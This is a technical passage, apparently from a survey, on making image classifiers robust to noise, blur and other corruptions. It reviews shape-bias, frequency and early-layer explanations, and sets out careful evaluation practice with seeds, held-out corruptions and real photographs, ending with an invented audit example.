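Researchers still use heat maps for diagnosis. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), which trains pruned networks to find flat solutions, reports smaller losses at low frequencies on CIFAR-10 than other pruned networks have, but leaves a similar analysis of larger pictures to future work. A full map for 32-by-32 pictures takes about 500 test runs, since opposite points on the grid represent the same wave. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) propose a measure that requires less computation, the Fourier transform of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. One backward pass per picture covers all frequencies, although a gradient describes only very small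 changes. They found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture, so one network's map may not apply to another.

### Stylized ImageNet and the preference for texture

Noise and blur destroy fine texture before they destroy outlines, so a network that recognises cats by their fur should fail at lower levels of corruption than one that recognises them by their shape.

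Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this preference with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

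To change the preference, they made Stylized ImageNet. A style-transfer program repainted every ImageNet picture once in the style of a randomly chosen painting, from a collection of 79,434. The object's outline mostly survives, but its texture no longer helps to identify it. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers to 81%. The robustness results depended on how the researchers combined the two datasets:

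| Training pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 60.2 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet alone | 76.7 | 73.8 |

Joint training lowered the error on 13 of the 15 corruption types. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that a shape-based representation is more robust because outlines stay relatively stable when textures change.

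The table doesn't establish that a preference for shape makes a network more robust. The network trained only on stylized pictures strongly preferred shape but had a slightly worse mCE than the ordinary one. The preference may still have helped, since this network's error rate on clean pictures was about 16 points higher and its mCE was nearly the same. Joint training changed more than the preference for shape, because the network also saw twice as many pictures, in a far greater variety of styles, and started from weights already trained on ImageNet. Style transfer could be helping simply as a strong augmentation.

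### Testing shape without the painted styles

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated shape from style. They trained ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet categories using edge maps, which are black-and-white line drawings made from the photographs by an edge detector. Edge maps keep the shape and remove the texture without adding any style.

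Most networks trained for 75 epochs on one kind of altered picture, then for another 75 on a mixture of those pictures and ordinary photographs. All were about 87% accurate on clean images, so general accuracy could not explain the differences between them. The middle columns show counts of the networks' answers to 100 pictures with conflicting cues.

| Altered training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Corruption accuracy (%) |
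|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but lowered corruption accuracy by almost three points. The blended pictures gave the best corruption accuracy with only 22 shape answers. In this experiment, a preference for shape was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. The broad pattern held for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation. On 200 categories, the network with more shape answers again had lower corruption accuracy (47.7%) than the network trained on stylized photographs alone (52.4%).

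Mummadi and colleagues attribute the gains to varied styles in pictures that still resemble photographs. That would also explain why accuracy fell when either the photograph or the stylized drawing dominated the blend. Borrowing styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as borrowing them from paintings. AugMix gets the same kind of benefit from mixing edited copies of an image with the original.

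The experiment is strong evidence that shape preference is not the main cause of robustness, though it could still make a smaller contribution. Edge maps look very different from photographs, and the researchers had to weight them at only 0.01 in the second stage of training to protect clean accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper reached a similar conclusion without edge maps. Across their 48 networks, shape preference did not explain robustness to corruptions, and networks with a stronger shape preference were less accurate on ordinary pictures.

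Even the claim that networks prefer texture now looks doubtful. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the conflicting pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the texture still contained pieces of shape. The people in the original study also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each viewer kept:

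| Cue removed | How | Ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Smoothing that preserves edges | 80% |
| Global shape | Shuffling a 3-by-3 grid of patches | 83% |
| Local shape | Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid of patches | 28% |

People kept 76% of their accuracy without local shape, and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. The ordinary network apparently depended most on small parts and short stretches of outline. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between patches, which may account for some of the drop to 28%. But if the result holds, noise and blur may reduce accuracy mainly by distorting small shapes, and training a network to rely less on texture would not address the main cause.

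### Early layers that lose information

The first layers of a network detect small, local patterns, which noise and blur should damage most. Yang, Shi and colleagues argued in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (August 2026) that these layers are more robust early in training than at the end.

They first attached linear probes to ResNet-50 at several depths and compared accuracy on clean and corrupted images. AugMix, Mixup and a modern training recipe all narrowed the accuracy gap in the deep layers but hardly changed it at layers 1 and 10, so established methods evidently leave the early layers much as they were.

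The researchers then followed ResNet-18 through training with two measures. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares a layer's outputs for clean pictures with its outputs for corrupted copies. In its simplest form it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(Z,\hat Z)=\frac{\|\hat Z^{\top}Z\|_F^2}{\|Z^{\top}Z\|_F\,\|\hat Z^{\top}\hat Z\|_F}$$

where each row of $Z$ holds the layer's outputs for one clean picture, $\hat Z$ holds the outputs for the corrupted copies, and each column has had its mean subtracted. $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of pictures form the same pattern, apart from rotation and overall scale. In the first layers, CKA fell steadily as training continued, and faster at higher severities. In the deeper layers it fluctuated without a clear decline.

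The other measure estimates mutual information, which is how much the corrupted picture's features reveal about the clean picture's. The estimate is based on how well a small model can use the features of one corrupted picture to pick out its clean original from a batch. The better the model does, the more information has survived. For the four corruption types tested, this information also declined in the early layers and stayed about level in the last stage.

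Yang and colleagues tested whether the early layers cause the final network's weakness. They took the early layers' weights from an early, a middle or a late epoch, froze them, and retrained all the other layers. When the researchers perturbed the input images, the loss was flatter in networks built on early weights than in those built on late weights. This is more direct evidence than the curves, which show only a decline alongside training, because the researchers varied the early layers themselves. The experiment measured flatness with respect to the images, whereas the flatness account discussed earlier concerns changes to the weights.

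### Freezing or rewinding the early layers

Yang and colleagues turned the finding into two training methods. Early-Phase Stabilization freezes the early layers:

1. Train the whole network as usual up to a chosen early epoch.
2. Fix the early layers at their current weights.
3. Train only the later layers for the remaining epochs.

Asymmetric Weight Reversion rewinds them:

1. Train the whole network, and save a copy of the early layers' weights at an early epoch.
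2. Continue training every layer for some time. In the tests, rewinding at epoch 20 worked best, and results dropped after epoch 35.
3. Replace the early layers' weights with the saved copy, and keep the later layers as they are.
4. Continue training, with a much lower learning rate for the early layers. Rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 worked about equally well, but 0.1 did not.

Neither freezing nor rewinding adds parameters or changes the finished network's structure. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with freezing and to 43.1% with rewinding. In the same comparison, SAM reached 39.8% and DAMP 41.4%. The gains from freezing and rewinding are useful, but both methods remain well below the 48% to 49% accuracy reached with AugMix and Gaussian noise on the same architecture.

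The methods can be combined with augmentation, usually at some cost to clean accuracy:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 76.1 | 71.7 |
| AugMix and freezing | 76.2 | 70.8 |
| AugMix and rewinding | 74.1 | 68.9 |
| AutoAugment | 76.4 | 73.2 |
| AutoAugment and freezing | 74.3 | 70.6 |
| AutoAugment and rewinding | 74.3 | 69.7 |

The AugMix baseline here is weak. The published AugMix network has an mCE of about 65, better than any row of the table, so it is unclear whether rewinding would improve a fully trained version. The benefit also depends heavily on the architecture. On a 100-category ImageNet-C, freezing lowered the mCE of a Wide ResNet-50 from 88.3 to 72.6, but that of MobileViT-S only from 88.8 to 87.8.

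One of the paper's checks weakens its explanation. The researchers varied the epoch at which they froze the early layers of ResNet-18, from 0 to 40. Freezing at epoch 0, which leaves those layers with their random starting weights, still beat ordinary training, and robustness declined slightly the later they froze the layers. If the early layers first had to learn robust features, freezing them at the start should have worked badly. Random filters may pass on most of the image, and long training on clean images may tune them to details that corruptions destroy. The intervention would then help by limiting that tuning, and there would be no early-learned robustness to preserve.

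It is also unclear how much information fully trained early layers have lost. Mummadi and colleagues froze all the convolutional weights of an ordinary trained network and retrained only the scale and shift in its normalisation layers, on images with a given corruption. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% on Gaussian blur and from 61.3% to 82.7% on speckle noise. Replacing the stored batch normalisation statistics, as described earlier, also raises accuracy considerably without changing the weights. Much of the necessary information was therefore still passing through the early layers at the end of training, but the rest of the network was not using it well.

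### Selecting robust units with Suppress and Diversify

A companion paper from the same month looks at single units instead of whole layers. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, call the chain of operations from the picture to one unit a pathway. They measure its sensitivity to a corruption $h$ by

$$D=\frac{\|z-\hat z\|}{\|x-h(x)\|}$$

where $z$ and $\hat z$ are the unit's outputs for the clean picture $x$ and the corrupted one. If fog changes a picture by 10 and the unit's output by 2, the ratio is 0.2. A pathway is robust if its average ratio is below a chosen threshold.

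In a trained ResNet-18, robust features were common in the first layers and became scarcer with depth. To test whether these features mattered, researchers ranked the first layer's pathways by robustness, kept either the more robust or the less robust half, and set the rest to zero. They then trained a new linear layer on clean images. The accuracy gap between clean and corrupted images was consistently smaller when the more robust half was kept.

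This intervention shows that the choice of early units affects the gap. However, a small gap can also result from low clean accuracy. And a low ratio doesn't make a unit useful, since a unit that always outputs zero would score perfectly.

The training method has a selection stage and a diversification stage:

1. Between epochs, compare how similar the units' outputs are for clean and corrupted pictures, with a bonus for later epochs, when features distinguish the categories better.
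2. Store the best-scoring group of units so far, and replace it if a later epoch produces a better one.
3. From the final group, keep the more robust half of the units.
4. Restore the group to full size with altered copies of those units, made by shuffling each filter's channels and then flipping or transposing it.

The copies add variety so that the network does not depend on a few patterns. Like the penalty on class selectivity, the method changes which kinds of units the network relies on, but it selects them by stability.

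With selection, ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 72.4, and its clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. An mCE of 72.4 corresponds to roughly 43% accuracy on corrupted images, about the same as with freezing or rewinding. With AugMix, selection lowered mCE from 72.8 to 68.1. The AugMix baselines in the two papers differ by 1.1 points, so smaller differences between these methods mean little. Freezing is easier to try first because selection is more complicated and requires corrupted images during training.

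### An experiment to separate the explanations

The three accounts overlap. Training on clean images rewards a network for using any detail that predicts the label, including detail that corruptions easily destroy. This detail is mostly small and high-frequency, and the early layers are the first to pick it up. In Yang and colleagues' tests, freezing and rewinding also lowered errors at middle and high frequencies and changed how the networks responded to shuffled patches, which the researchers interpreted as greater use of global shape. Because this one intervention changed all three measures at once, we cannot tell from its success which of them matters.

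The frequency, shape and early-layer explanations differ most clearly in their predictions for fog. If robustness depends on frequency, anything that shifts a network towards low frequencies should help with noise and hurt in fog. If it depends on shape, a network that relies more on outlines should do better wherever the outline survives, including in light fog. If it depends on the early layers, protecting them could help with both noise and fog, whatever the heat map looks like.

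An experiment could compare four versions of the same network, with several seeds each and similar clean accuracy:

- an ordinary network;
- one with early layers frozen at their random starting weights;
- one with early layers frozen after about five epochs;
- an ordinary network behind a low-pass filter, with the filter's strength chosen so that the heat map matches that of the network frozen after five epochs.

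Comparing the filtered network with the one frozen after five epochs would test whether frequency alone explains the effect of freezing. If both became more accurate on noisy images and lost the same amount of accuracy in fog, frequency would be a sufficient explanation. If only the filtered network lost accuracy in fog, the early layers would have to contribute something else. Removing cues, as Burgert and colleagues did, would measure each network's reliance on shape and show whether it predicts the remaining differences, though the edge-map results make that unlikely. Comparing the two frozen networks would test whether early training creates anything worth preserving. If it does, the network frozen after five epochs should be more robust than the one with random early layers.

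A further test would measure the lost information directly by freezing the early layers from epoch 5 and from the last epoch, then training new later layers on top of each set with corrupted pictures. The scores would show how much information each set of early layers preserves, though they would not count as robustness to unseen corruptions. If the early layers from the last epoch did as well as those from epoch 5, the information had not been lost, and the remedy would lie in the later layers and the normalisation.

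## Checking that a gain is real

Freezing a network's early layers raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C by about three points, and many other published gains are smaller. Gains of this size can have causes other than greater robustness. The new network may have had a lucky random seed, or its developer may have tuned its settings on the test corruptions. It may also classify all pictures better, corrupted or not, or have trained on pictures that happen to resemble the corrupted ones. The checks below cover these possibilities in order, ending with tests on real photographs.

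### Repeating the training with new seeds

With one run per recipe, nobody can separate the recipe's effect from chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) measured the effect of chance by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. It also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from the same pre-trained weights. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The corrupted images have severity 5.

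| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

The copies were almost equally accurate on clean pictures, but on pixelated ones the accuracy of two randomly chosen ResNet-50s would differ by about 2.7 points on average. Clean accuracy could not be used to identify the more robust copies, since it had no detectable correlation with accuracy on any of the corruptions. Training on clean pictures apparently does not determine how well a network classifies pixelated ones, so the result depends on the seed.

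An average over all corruption types and severities varies less between seeds than the score on a single type, because chance highs on some types partly cancel chance lows on others. The standard deviation between seeds works out at about 0.3 to 1.3 points for the CIFAR-10-C averages of Mason-Williams and colleagues.

Suppose that a new recipe truly adds $d$ points, and that runs of either recipe vary with a standard deviation of $s$ points. With $n$ seeds per recipe, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

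$$n\approx16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2+1$$

seeds. With $s=1$ and $d=2$, that makes five.

| Standard deviation between seeds | Seeds per recipe for a two-point gain | Seeds per recipe for a one-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 17 | 65 |

The formula gives two runs for the first entry, but two runs give only a very rough estimate of the spread. Detecting a two-point gain for ResNet-50 on severely pixelated pictures would take about 24 seeds per recipe.

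Training both recipes with matched seeds, so that they share starting weights and picture order, can reduce the number of seeds needed, because the developer can subtract the scores seed by seed. The differences have a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of each recipe's scores across seeds and $r$ is the correlation between the two recipes' scores. At $r=0.5$, roughly half as many seeds are enough. Matching helps little when $r$ is near zero, which may happen if a recipe greatly changes the course of training.

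### Keeping the test corruptions out of the tuning

Suppose a developer trains one network at each of ten settings, tests all ten on CIFAR-10-C and reports the best. If the settings are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be about 1.5 points above the true average. With 20 settings, the false gain is about 1.9 points. Keeping the best of several seeds, or testing the network after every epoch and keeping the highest-scoring checkpoint, also inflates the result. The inflation is smaller for checkpoints than for the same number of separate runs because neighbouring checkpoints are so similar.

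Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds removes the luck of having picked a run that happened to score well. It doesn't help if the setting suits ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types better than other corruptions. For example, a developer who tunes the strength of training noise on ImageNet-C may end up near the benchmark's noise levels. In earlier experiments, training at those levels raised accuracy on noise but helped less on other corruptions.

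Wang and colleagues define the test so that nobody may choose checkpoints, architectures or settings by their performance on the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four validation corruptions, which researchers can use for tuning instead of the 15 test types. A network that does well by chance on speckle noise, a validation corruption, will probably also do well by chance on Gaussian noise, a test corruption, so the final test should still use newly trained copies.

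The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. If the new method gets ten tuning trials and the baseline keeps its default settings, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning.

### Comparing recipes at equal clean accuracy

A recipe can raise corruption accuracy just by producing a better classifier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* evaluated 204 ImageNet networks and found that higher clean accuracy explained many apparent gains in robustness. Its effective robustness, mentioned earlier, is

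$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are a network's accuracies on standard and altered pictures, and $\beta$ is the line for ordinary networks. The paper fits that line to 78 networks after replacing each accuracy $a$ with $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

Someone comparing two recipes can draw a shorter version of this line by training the baseline for different numbers of epochs. Suppose it reaches these accuracies:

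| Baseline training | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs | 92.0 | 70.0 |
| 100 epochs | 94.0 | 73.0 |
| 200 epochs | 95.0 | 74.5 |

In this range, each additional point of clean accuracy comes with 1.5 points of corruption accuracy. If a new recipe reaches 95.0% clean accuracy and 76.5% corruption accuracy after 100 epochs, its corruption accuracy is 3.5 points above the 100-epoch baseline's. Its higher clean accuracy explains 1.5 of those points, and the other two are a gain in robustness. To compare the networks at equal clean accuracy, it is better to improve the baseline than to stop the new network early, because robustness can itself change during training. The comparison should use averages over seeds, since clean accuracy barely predicts corruption accuracy among networks that differ only in their seed.

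A network can keep the same corruption gap as its predecessor and still be less robust than its clean accuracy predicts. Suppose a recipe raises clean accuracy from 94% to 96% and corruption accuracy from 73% to 75%, so the gap stays at 21 points. The user gets two more correct labels per 100 pictures of either kind, which is a useful gain. But errors fall by a third on clean pictures and by only 7% on corrupted ones. If the 1.5-to-1 line above still holds at 96%, the expected corruption accuracy is 76%, slightly more than the new network achieves. For the two DenseNets compared earlier, corruption accuracy rose about twice as much as clean accuracy, so a constant gap there would have been a poor result.

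### Testing on unfamiliar corruptions

Developers usually remove the benchmark's corruptions from their augmentations, but an augmentation can look like a corruption without being the same operation. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks with one type of simple edit each and tested them on motion blur. Their program overlaid several edited copies of a picture, and a few overlaid copies that have been shifted look like motion blur. Shifting, shearing and rotating helped a lot, while colour edits had no effect.

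To measure such resemblance, they describe each edit or corruption $t$ by how it moves a network's features on average:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the output of the last hidden layer for picture $x$, in a network trained with only standard augmentation. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

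where $A$ is a large random sample of the scheme's edits and the expectation averages over random versions of the corruption.

The formula uses the closest edit instead of the average one because a few similar pictures in training can be enough to keep error on a corruption low. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. Suppose a corruption moves two features by (3, 0) on average, and a scheme's edits move them by (3, 1), (−3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −5). The edits average (0, 0), which is three units from the corruption, but the closest edit is only one unit away, so training still includes pictures much like the corrupted ones.

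They computed this distance for 512 schemes, one for every subset of nine simple edits, and trained a network with each. For 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained with schemes closer to a corruption usually made fewer errors on it. For example, solarising brought a scheme closer to impulse noise, since both insert bright pixels. The distance did not predict error well for brightness, possibly because the features poorly represent a single overall property of the picture.

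If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble nothing in the benchmark. ImageNet-C-bar tests this prediction. Mintun and colleagues built it as follows:

1. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, colour distortions, noise and objects that hide part of the picture.
2. They generated many candidate test sets, keeping the average error of an ordinary network close to its error on ImageNet-C, so that the new set would be no harder.
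3. They measured how much each corruption increased a set's distance from ImageNet-C, using average features this time.
4. They kept the ten corruptions with the largest contributions, at five severities each.

The ten corruptions include checkerboards, sparkles and the rippling light seen through water. The researchers chose them before looking at any augmentation's results. CIFAR-10-C-bar is a matching set for CIFAR-10. The table gives the reduction in average error, in percentage points, compared with standard augmentation. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square part of the picture, and adversarial noise training learns which noise harms the network most.

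| Dataset | Augmentation | Gain on the original set | Gain on the new set | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| ImageNet | Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| ImageNet | AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial noise training | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| ImageNet | DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
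| ImageNet | DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment | 7.6 | 6.1 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch Gaussian | 10.0 | 3.3 | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | AugMix | 15.9 | 11.1 | 70% |

Every gain was smaller on the new set of corruptions, but none disappeared. Patch Gaussian and AugMix had nearly equal errors on ImageNet-C (49.3% and 49.2%), but AugMix's error was more than four points lower on the new set. Augmentation schemes with varied edits kept more of their benefit than training with noise did. This fits the distance measure, because varied edits are more likely to come near a new corruption by chance.

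The new set may be harder in some way that affects robust networks most. To test this, Mintun and colleagues evaluated five networks that owe their robustness mainly to architecture or extra data. Three had lower error on the new set than on ImageNet-C, one had almost the same error, and one had error 1.1 points higher. The resemblance between augmented training images and ImageNet-C's corruptions is therefore the best explanation for most of the shrinkage in the gains. The explanation is less clear for Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures don't obviously look like any test corruption.

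Even the smaller gains depended on a few corruption types. With the checkerboard corruptions and one kind of noise excluded, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had errors of 57.3% and 57.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, against 57.4% for the baseline. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by just over 2 points on inverse sparkles.

Mintun and colleagues also point out that the official validation corruptions are too similar to the test types. A developer who selects runs by their results on Gaussian blur avoids inflating the final score with runs that happened to do well on defocus blur, but can't tell whether the recipe fails on everything unlike a blur. They recommend holding out corruption types for the final test, as is done with pictures, and choosing types unlike those used in development. A developer who has tuned on the four validation types can use ImageNet-C-bar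 as the final test if they didn't also use it for tuning.

### Depth-aware corruptions

The benchmark's fog ignores how far away things are, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use a standard optical model instead:

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

In this formula, $x$ is a position in the picture, $R$ the clean picture, $I$ the foggy one, $A$ the colour of the fog, $d$ the distance from the camera and $\beta$ the fog's thickness. At $\beta=0.1$ per metre, a dog five metres away keeps 61% of its contrast, and a house 30 metres away keeps only 5%. Other corruptions in the set blur the background while the foreground stays sharp, or simulate camera movement that streaks near objects more than far ones. ImageNet has no distance measurements, so the version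 for classifiers, ImageNet-3DCC, uses distances estimated by another network.

Classifiers ranked in broadly the same order on ImageNet-3DCC as on ImageNet-C, but some gains were smaller or absent. Adversarial noise training beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but only equalled it on ImageNet-3DCC, where combining DeepAugment with AugMix also helped much less. ImageNet-3DCC's corruptions seem reasonably realistic. Kar and colleagues refocused 200 pictures with both their method and commercial visual-effects software, and a network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. However, that network estimated the orientation of surfaces rather than classifying objects.

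### When the training pictures already contain the corruptions

ImageNet-C is a weak test of how a model trained on web pictures handles unfamiliar input, because web collections already contain the benchmark's corruptions. Li and colleagues searched one such collection, LAION, for the names of the corruptions and easily found similar pictures. A network trained on such a collection may recognise a foggy bus because its training data included many foggy buses. That is useful on a foggy road, but it doesn't show how the network will handle a corruption absent from its training data. The same caution applies to the low mCE of DINOv3 and similar models.

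Networks trained on computer-generated pictures, which are usually free of such damage, provide indirect support. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 70% of its clean accuracy under shot noise, while one trained on generated pictures kept 12%. For a vision transformer, the shares were 75% and 57%. The paper attributes the difference to corruptions already present in real photographs. This is only part of the evidence, because generated pictures also differ from real ones in other ways, and the networks trained on them had much lower clean accuracy.

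LAION-C tries to make the test distortions unfamiliar to classifiers again. Its six artificial distortions are mosaics, bent vertical lines, shifted "glitch" bands, overlaid shapes, pasted stickers and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. To check that they are unfamiliar, Li and colleagues computed the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the features of two image collections differ statistically. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

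Networks also score lower on LAION-C, but a distortion can lower scores simply by destroying the picture. To test for this, the researchers fine-tuned a large vision transformer on training pictures with the same distortions. The table shows the transformer's accuracy in per cent.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
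| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Glitch | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| None | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Most of the pictures evidently still held enough information to classify them, although the fine-tuned network may use cues that no person would. LAION-C is the better choice for testing whether a web-trained model generalises. It can't predict accuracy on a particular camera, because cameras don't produce mosaics, and it has only 16 broad categories.

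### Real photographs

Two well-known studies seem to conflict on whether gains on simulated corruptions carry over to real pictures. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found little or no transfer and reported that only training on larger, more varied data helped with several natural changes. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest error.

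The studies tested different kinds of change. The natural sets in the first contain new photographs of the same categories, objects in unusual settings, and video frames, most of which are not noisy or blurred. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same limit when they tested changes other than blur. A network trained on North American shop fronts misclassified 56.7% of French ones, about twice its usual error rate, and with each of four augmentations the error was still between 55.4% and 59.3%. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains transfer when the simulated and real changes look alike. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise found that some selections of simulated corruptions predict robustness to natural ones much better than others.

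Weather shows how uneven the resemblance can be. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared scores on simulated corruptions at severity 3 with scores on real driving pictures taken in bad conditions:

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
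|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are, on average, a reliable stand-in for real ones. The high average correlation may partly reflect general quality, because better networks tend to do better on both, and the analysis doesn't adjust for performance on clean images. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a gain on the benchmark's fog is weak evidence of a gain in real fog. The study also tested networks on a different task from classifying whole images.

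The random seed also affects results on real images. In the study that trained the 50 ResNet-50s, ten copies of an eye-disease classifier differed only in their starting weights for fine-tuning. Their results varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

The best final test is a set of labelled photographs taken by the intended camera in poor conditions. The set has to be fairly large to detect a small gain. If exactly one of the two networks being compared is right on a share $q$ of the $N$ photographs, the difference in their accuracies has a standard error of about $\sqrt{q/N}$. With $q=10\%$ and 1,000 photographs, that is one percentage point, so a true two-point gain could easily look like chance. About 2,000 photographs would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

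### Auditing a claimed gain of two points

In an invented example, researchers claim that a new training setting raises a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 74.0% to 76.0%. Both scores cover the same 15 corruption types at all five severities. The researchers report one run each for the old and new settings, and the new setting scored highest of the eight they tried on the test corruptions.

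The auditor first trains both recipes with five new, matched seeds:

| Seed | Baseline (%) | New setting (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1 | 74.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 75.1 | 76.1 | 1.0 |
| Average | 74.0 | 75.5 | 1.5 |

The mean difference has a standard error of 0.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 2.4. So there is a gain, but the best estimate is 1.5 points, half a point below the earlier figure. Picking the best of eight noisy runs could easily account for that half point.

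The auditor then checks the tuning by comparing the eight settings again on held-out training pictures with the four validation corruptions, and runs eight tuning trials for the baseline too. The same setting performs best again, and the baseline still does best with its default, so the gain is still 1.5 points.

The new setting also raises clean accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.9%, so the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy narrows only from 20.0 to 19.4 points. When the auditor trains the baseline for 150 epochs instead of 100, again with five seeds, the baseline reaches 94.9% on clean images and 75.2% on corrupted ones. The new setting's lead on corrupted images is then 0.3 points, well within the variation between seeds.

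On CIFAR-10-C-bar, the new setting beats the original baseline by 1.4 points and the longer-trained one by 0.2. The gain has hardly shrunk on these unfamiliar corruptions, as one would expect from a better classifier. On 2,000 blurred and badly lit photographs of the ten categories, the new setting leads the longer-trained baseline by 0.2 points, but the standard error is 0.7, so this test can't show which is better.

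The results support a gain of about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10-C from the paper's setting, nearly all of it through higher general accuracy. They don't show that the setting makes the network more robust than other networks with the same clean accuracy. The setting is still worth using, because 100 epochs with it give roughly the same results as 150 epochs with the baseline.
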